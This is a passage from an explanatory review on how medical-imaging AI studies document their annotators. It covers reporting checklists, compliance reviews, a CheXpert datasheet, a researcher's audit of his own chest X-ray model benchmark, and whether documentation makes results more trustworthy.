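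Neither checklist asks for each reader's own labels. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024) goes further than both on other points. Its seven-part framework, CLEARR-AI, covers how the team recruited its annotators, the annotators' relationship to the developer, whether annotators could edit earlier annotations, what distinguishes an "expert" adjudicator from the others, and any changes made during the study, with reasons. Elfer and colleagues applied it to their own pilot study of breast cancer slides and reported that they had not explicitly specified which patients or slides qualified. FDA scientists led that project, but the framework is not an FDA requirement.

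For studies in which software outlines organs or tumours, *RIDGE* also covers whether people drew the outlines by hand or edited an algorithm's draft, which matters because a draft can anchor the people editing it. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 guidance documents for AI in radiology, 13 of which call for a description of the reference standard or the annotation process.

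Regulators' expectations apply to companies that sell medical devices, not to people who publish benchmarks. In non-binding guidance on computer-assisted detection software for radiology, the FDA recommends that if clinicians set the reference standard, the company report their number, qualifications and experience, the instructions and clinical information they received, and the method for combining their answers. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation, but it doesn't list what to record about each annotator.

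### How often published studies comply

Three reviews counted what researchers report about annotators.

| Review | Covers | Who the annotators were | Figure for agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* | 186 cancer-imaging studies, 2016–2020 | 40% name a radiologist with the relevant subspecialty, 32% a radiologist of unspecified expertise | 18% |
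| Sultana and colleagues | 28 datasets of cervical smear images, 2005–2025 | 27 give qualifications, 21 the number of annotators | 4 datasets |
| *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* | 44 dental studies | 37 give the number of annotators | 17 studies |

Researchers usually say who the readers were but much less often how well they agreed. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) describes four cervical datasets, of which only two measured agreement. Counting all four would overstate how often agreement is reported, because the other two only gave rules for building the dataset. One kept only the cells on which all annotators agreed, and the other gave a threshold for merging overlapping boxes. In one of the datasets that did measure agreement, kappa among 16 screeners ranged from 0.57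 to 0.86. In the other, readers agreed on 94% of cells when they only had to separate two classes, but on 74% when they used all eight diagnostic categories. Reporting only the 94% would make the labels for the finer diagnoses look much more reliable than they are.

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) pooled earlier reviews that had graded 421 studies against the 2020 checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Eleven items were each missing from at least half of the studies, but none of them concerned annotators. This seems to contradict the low figures above, probably in part because the reviews graded differently. The pooled review counted a partly reported item as reported. The cancer-imaging review counted item 18 only if a study gave both the variability between readers and the method for combining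 their answers, and only 16% did. The pooled review also found a weak downward trend in the reporting of reader variability between 1997 and 2024.

### A datasheet for CheXpert

A datasheet answers a fixed list of questions about a dataset, covering why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote one for CheXpert in *Structured dataset documentation* (2021), two years after the dataset's release. They used the original paper, the project's website and the code repository of its labelling program. Three of the five authors had worked on CheXpert, and the other two, from Florida Atlantic University, had not.

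The datasheet lists details that are easy to miss in the original paper. Three board-certified radiologists labelled the validation set, and eight labelled the test set. Each radiologist could answer "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent", but the makers then reduced these answers to yes or no, so the final labels do not show how sure anyone was. Each test label is the majority vote of five radiologists. Three of the five also labelled the validation set, and only the other two were picked at random.

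Three of the five radiologists on the test panel also labelled the validation set, so a system could score somewhat higher on this test set than it would against five new radiologists. Developers choose the version of their system that does best on the validation set, which favours versions that match those three radiologists' habits. Whenever the three agree, their majority decides the test label. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, and a reader who knows only that "radiologists labelled the test set" would have no reason to suspect it.

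Much of the information listed in the table at the start of this section is still missing. Garbin and colleagues give no years of practice, subspecialties, task training, individual readings or agreement figures for the radiologists. They report that nobody can tell which X-ray machine took which image. They could have filled some of the gaps, since the separate description of CheXpert's test annotations gives agreement for several findings. For the rest, an outsider working from published sources is limited to what the makers chose to publish.

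The datasheet also contains slips. It says there are eleven diseases but lists twelve, and in one place it calls the public training and validation sets "test and validation sets". It says majority voting cannot rule out errors in the radiologists' labels, but calls the process accurate without giving a measurement. Three of the datasheet's authors were judging their own dataset.

### An audit that withdrew its own benchmark

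A published account can also describe an experiment that never took place. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, published in July 2026, is an audit by Mateusz Kozłowski, an independent researcher in Kraków, of his own pilot benchmark. The pilot had asked five families of AI models to write reports on 30 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, each with two prompts, for 300 planned calls. Software extracted labels from the models' reports and compared them with labels from the radiologists' reports. Kozłowski checked the protocol against the code, the image files, the saved outputs and the public archive, without rerunning any model. He proposed a "contract" of eight clauses, which are checks that would stop the work when a record does not match what it describes.

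| What the protocol described | What the files showed | Clause that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, A and B | All 60 calls to Claude used a third prompt | Prompt: store the exact text sent with each call |
| 30 independent cases, seen from the front or back | 28 patients, one side view and four X-rays with no recorded view | Cohort: check patients and views before any call |
| Standard greyscale | Black and white reversed on four X-rays | Pixel: record how the software converted each image |
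| A nearly complete set of outputs | 297 reports; one file missing and two empty, though logged as successful | Output: match every planned call to a finished report |
| Complete automatic labels | For five reports, the labelling software received only the first 4,000 characters | Annotation: keep its input and raw output |
| Corrected results everywhere | Old model names and figures still in the public archive | Release: rebuild every file from one source |

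The statistical comparison was also faulty. The program deleted missing results separately for each condition and then paired the remaining ones by their position in the list, so after the first gap it could compare one patient's result with another's. Kozłowski fixed this and recalculated the statistics, but the prompt comparison had never been run, and recalculating could not correct that. He withdrew the ranking of the models and the claim that one prompt reduced hallucinations.

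Labelling choices alone could change which prompt looked better. "No Finding" supplied 10 of the 38 positive reference labels, although it means the opposite of the other 13 categories. Leaving it out reversed the result for one model family, and counting the AI's uncertain statements as positive reversed it for another. The annotation clause would require separate fields for the reference labels, the software's raw output, any readers' decisions and the rule for uncertain statements, so that others could rerun the scoring with different choices. The clause would have revealed the shortened reports, but not whether the labels matched the X-rays.

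So far, neither the annotation clause nor the clause on recording the exact model version behind each call has been implemented. Kozłowski released 36 automatic tests for parts of the other six clauses, and they run mainly on artificial records. The audit covers one small project, and the same person designed, ran and judged it, so it does not show how common such failures are.

### Does documentation make a result more trustworthy?

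The case for documentation rests on five premises:

1. A system's score depends on the test labels.
2. The labels depend on who made them, what those people saw and how they settled disputes.
3. Someone who knows these things can estimate how the labels are wrong.
4. The published account matches what the annotators did.
5. People use the account, or having to write it makes the benchmark's makers more careful.

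Researchers have measured the first two. Corrected labels raised leading models' scores on MedCalc-Bench by 16 to 23 points, and one AI program's sensitivity ranged from 87.0% to 97.5% across five expert standards for the same 100 Korean X-rays. The third has support wherever somebody has compared a type of label with a stronger test, as the Korean team did with CT and pathology. For the fourth, Kozłowski's audit shows that an account can be unintentionally false, but nobody has measured how often that happens. The fifth is only argued. The reviews of compliance count what papers report, without testing whether well-documented datasets contain fewer wrong labels or whether documentation changes how anyone reads a score.

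One objection is that credentials do not guarantee accuracy. The dental review, by Alkhattab and Bokhary, describes two specialists who independently read 1,717 X-rays of tooth roots and disagreed on 377 teeth, or 22%. On each of those teeth, at least one qualified specialist was presumably wrong. This is a reason for a benchmark to report not only its readers' qualifications but also their individual labels and their results on cases with known answers, which measure accuracy more directly.

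A record can also be complete and still describe wrong labels. In a study of human cadavers, readers of a single digital dental X-ray found only 27% of the inflamed roots that examination of the tissue confirmed. A dataset of such X-rays could have every entry in the table at the start of this section, with excellent agreement between its readers, and still miss nearly three quarters of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this would do to a system that simply reproduces the readers' labels. If its reported sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98%, its sensitivity for the disease itself is

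0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

The first term covers the diseased roots that the readers found, and the second covers those they missed but the system flags by chance. A real system might do better by picking up signs the readers overlooked, or slightly worse by tending to miss the same roots they did.

Good documentation states that the readers saw only the X-ray, though this does not correct the labels. A dentist who knows how much such an X-ray misses can then give less weight to the 90%. Someone who doesn't know this may take long, careful documentation as a sign that the labels are right.
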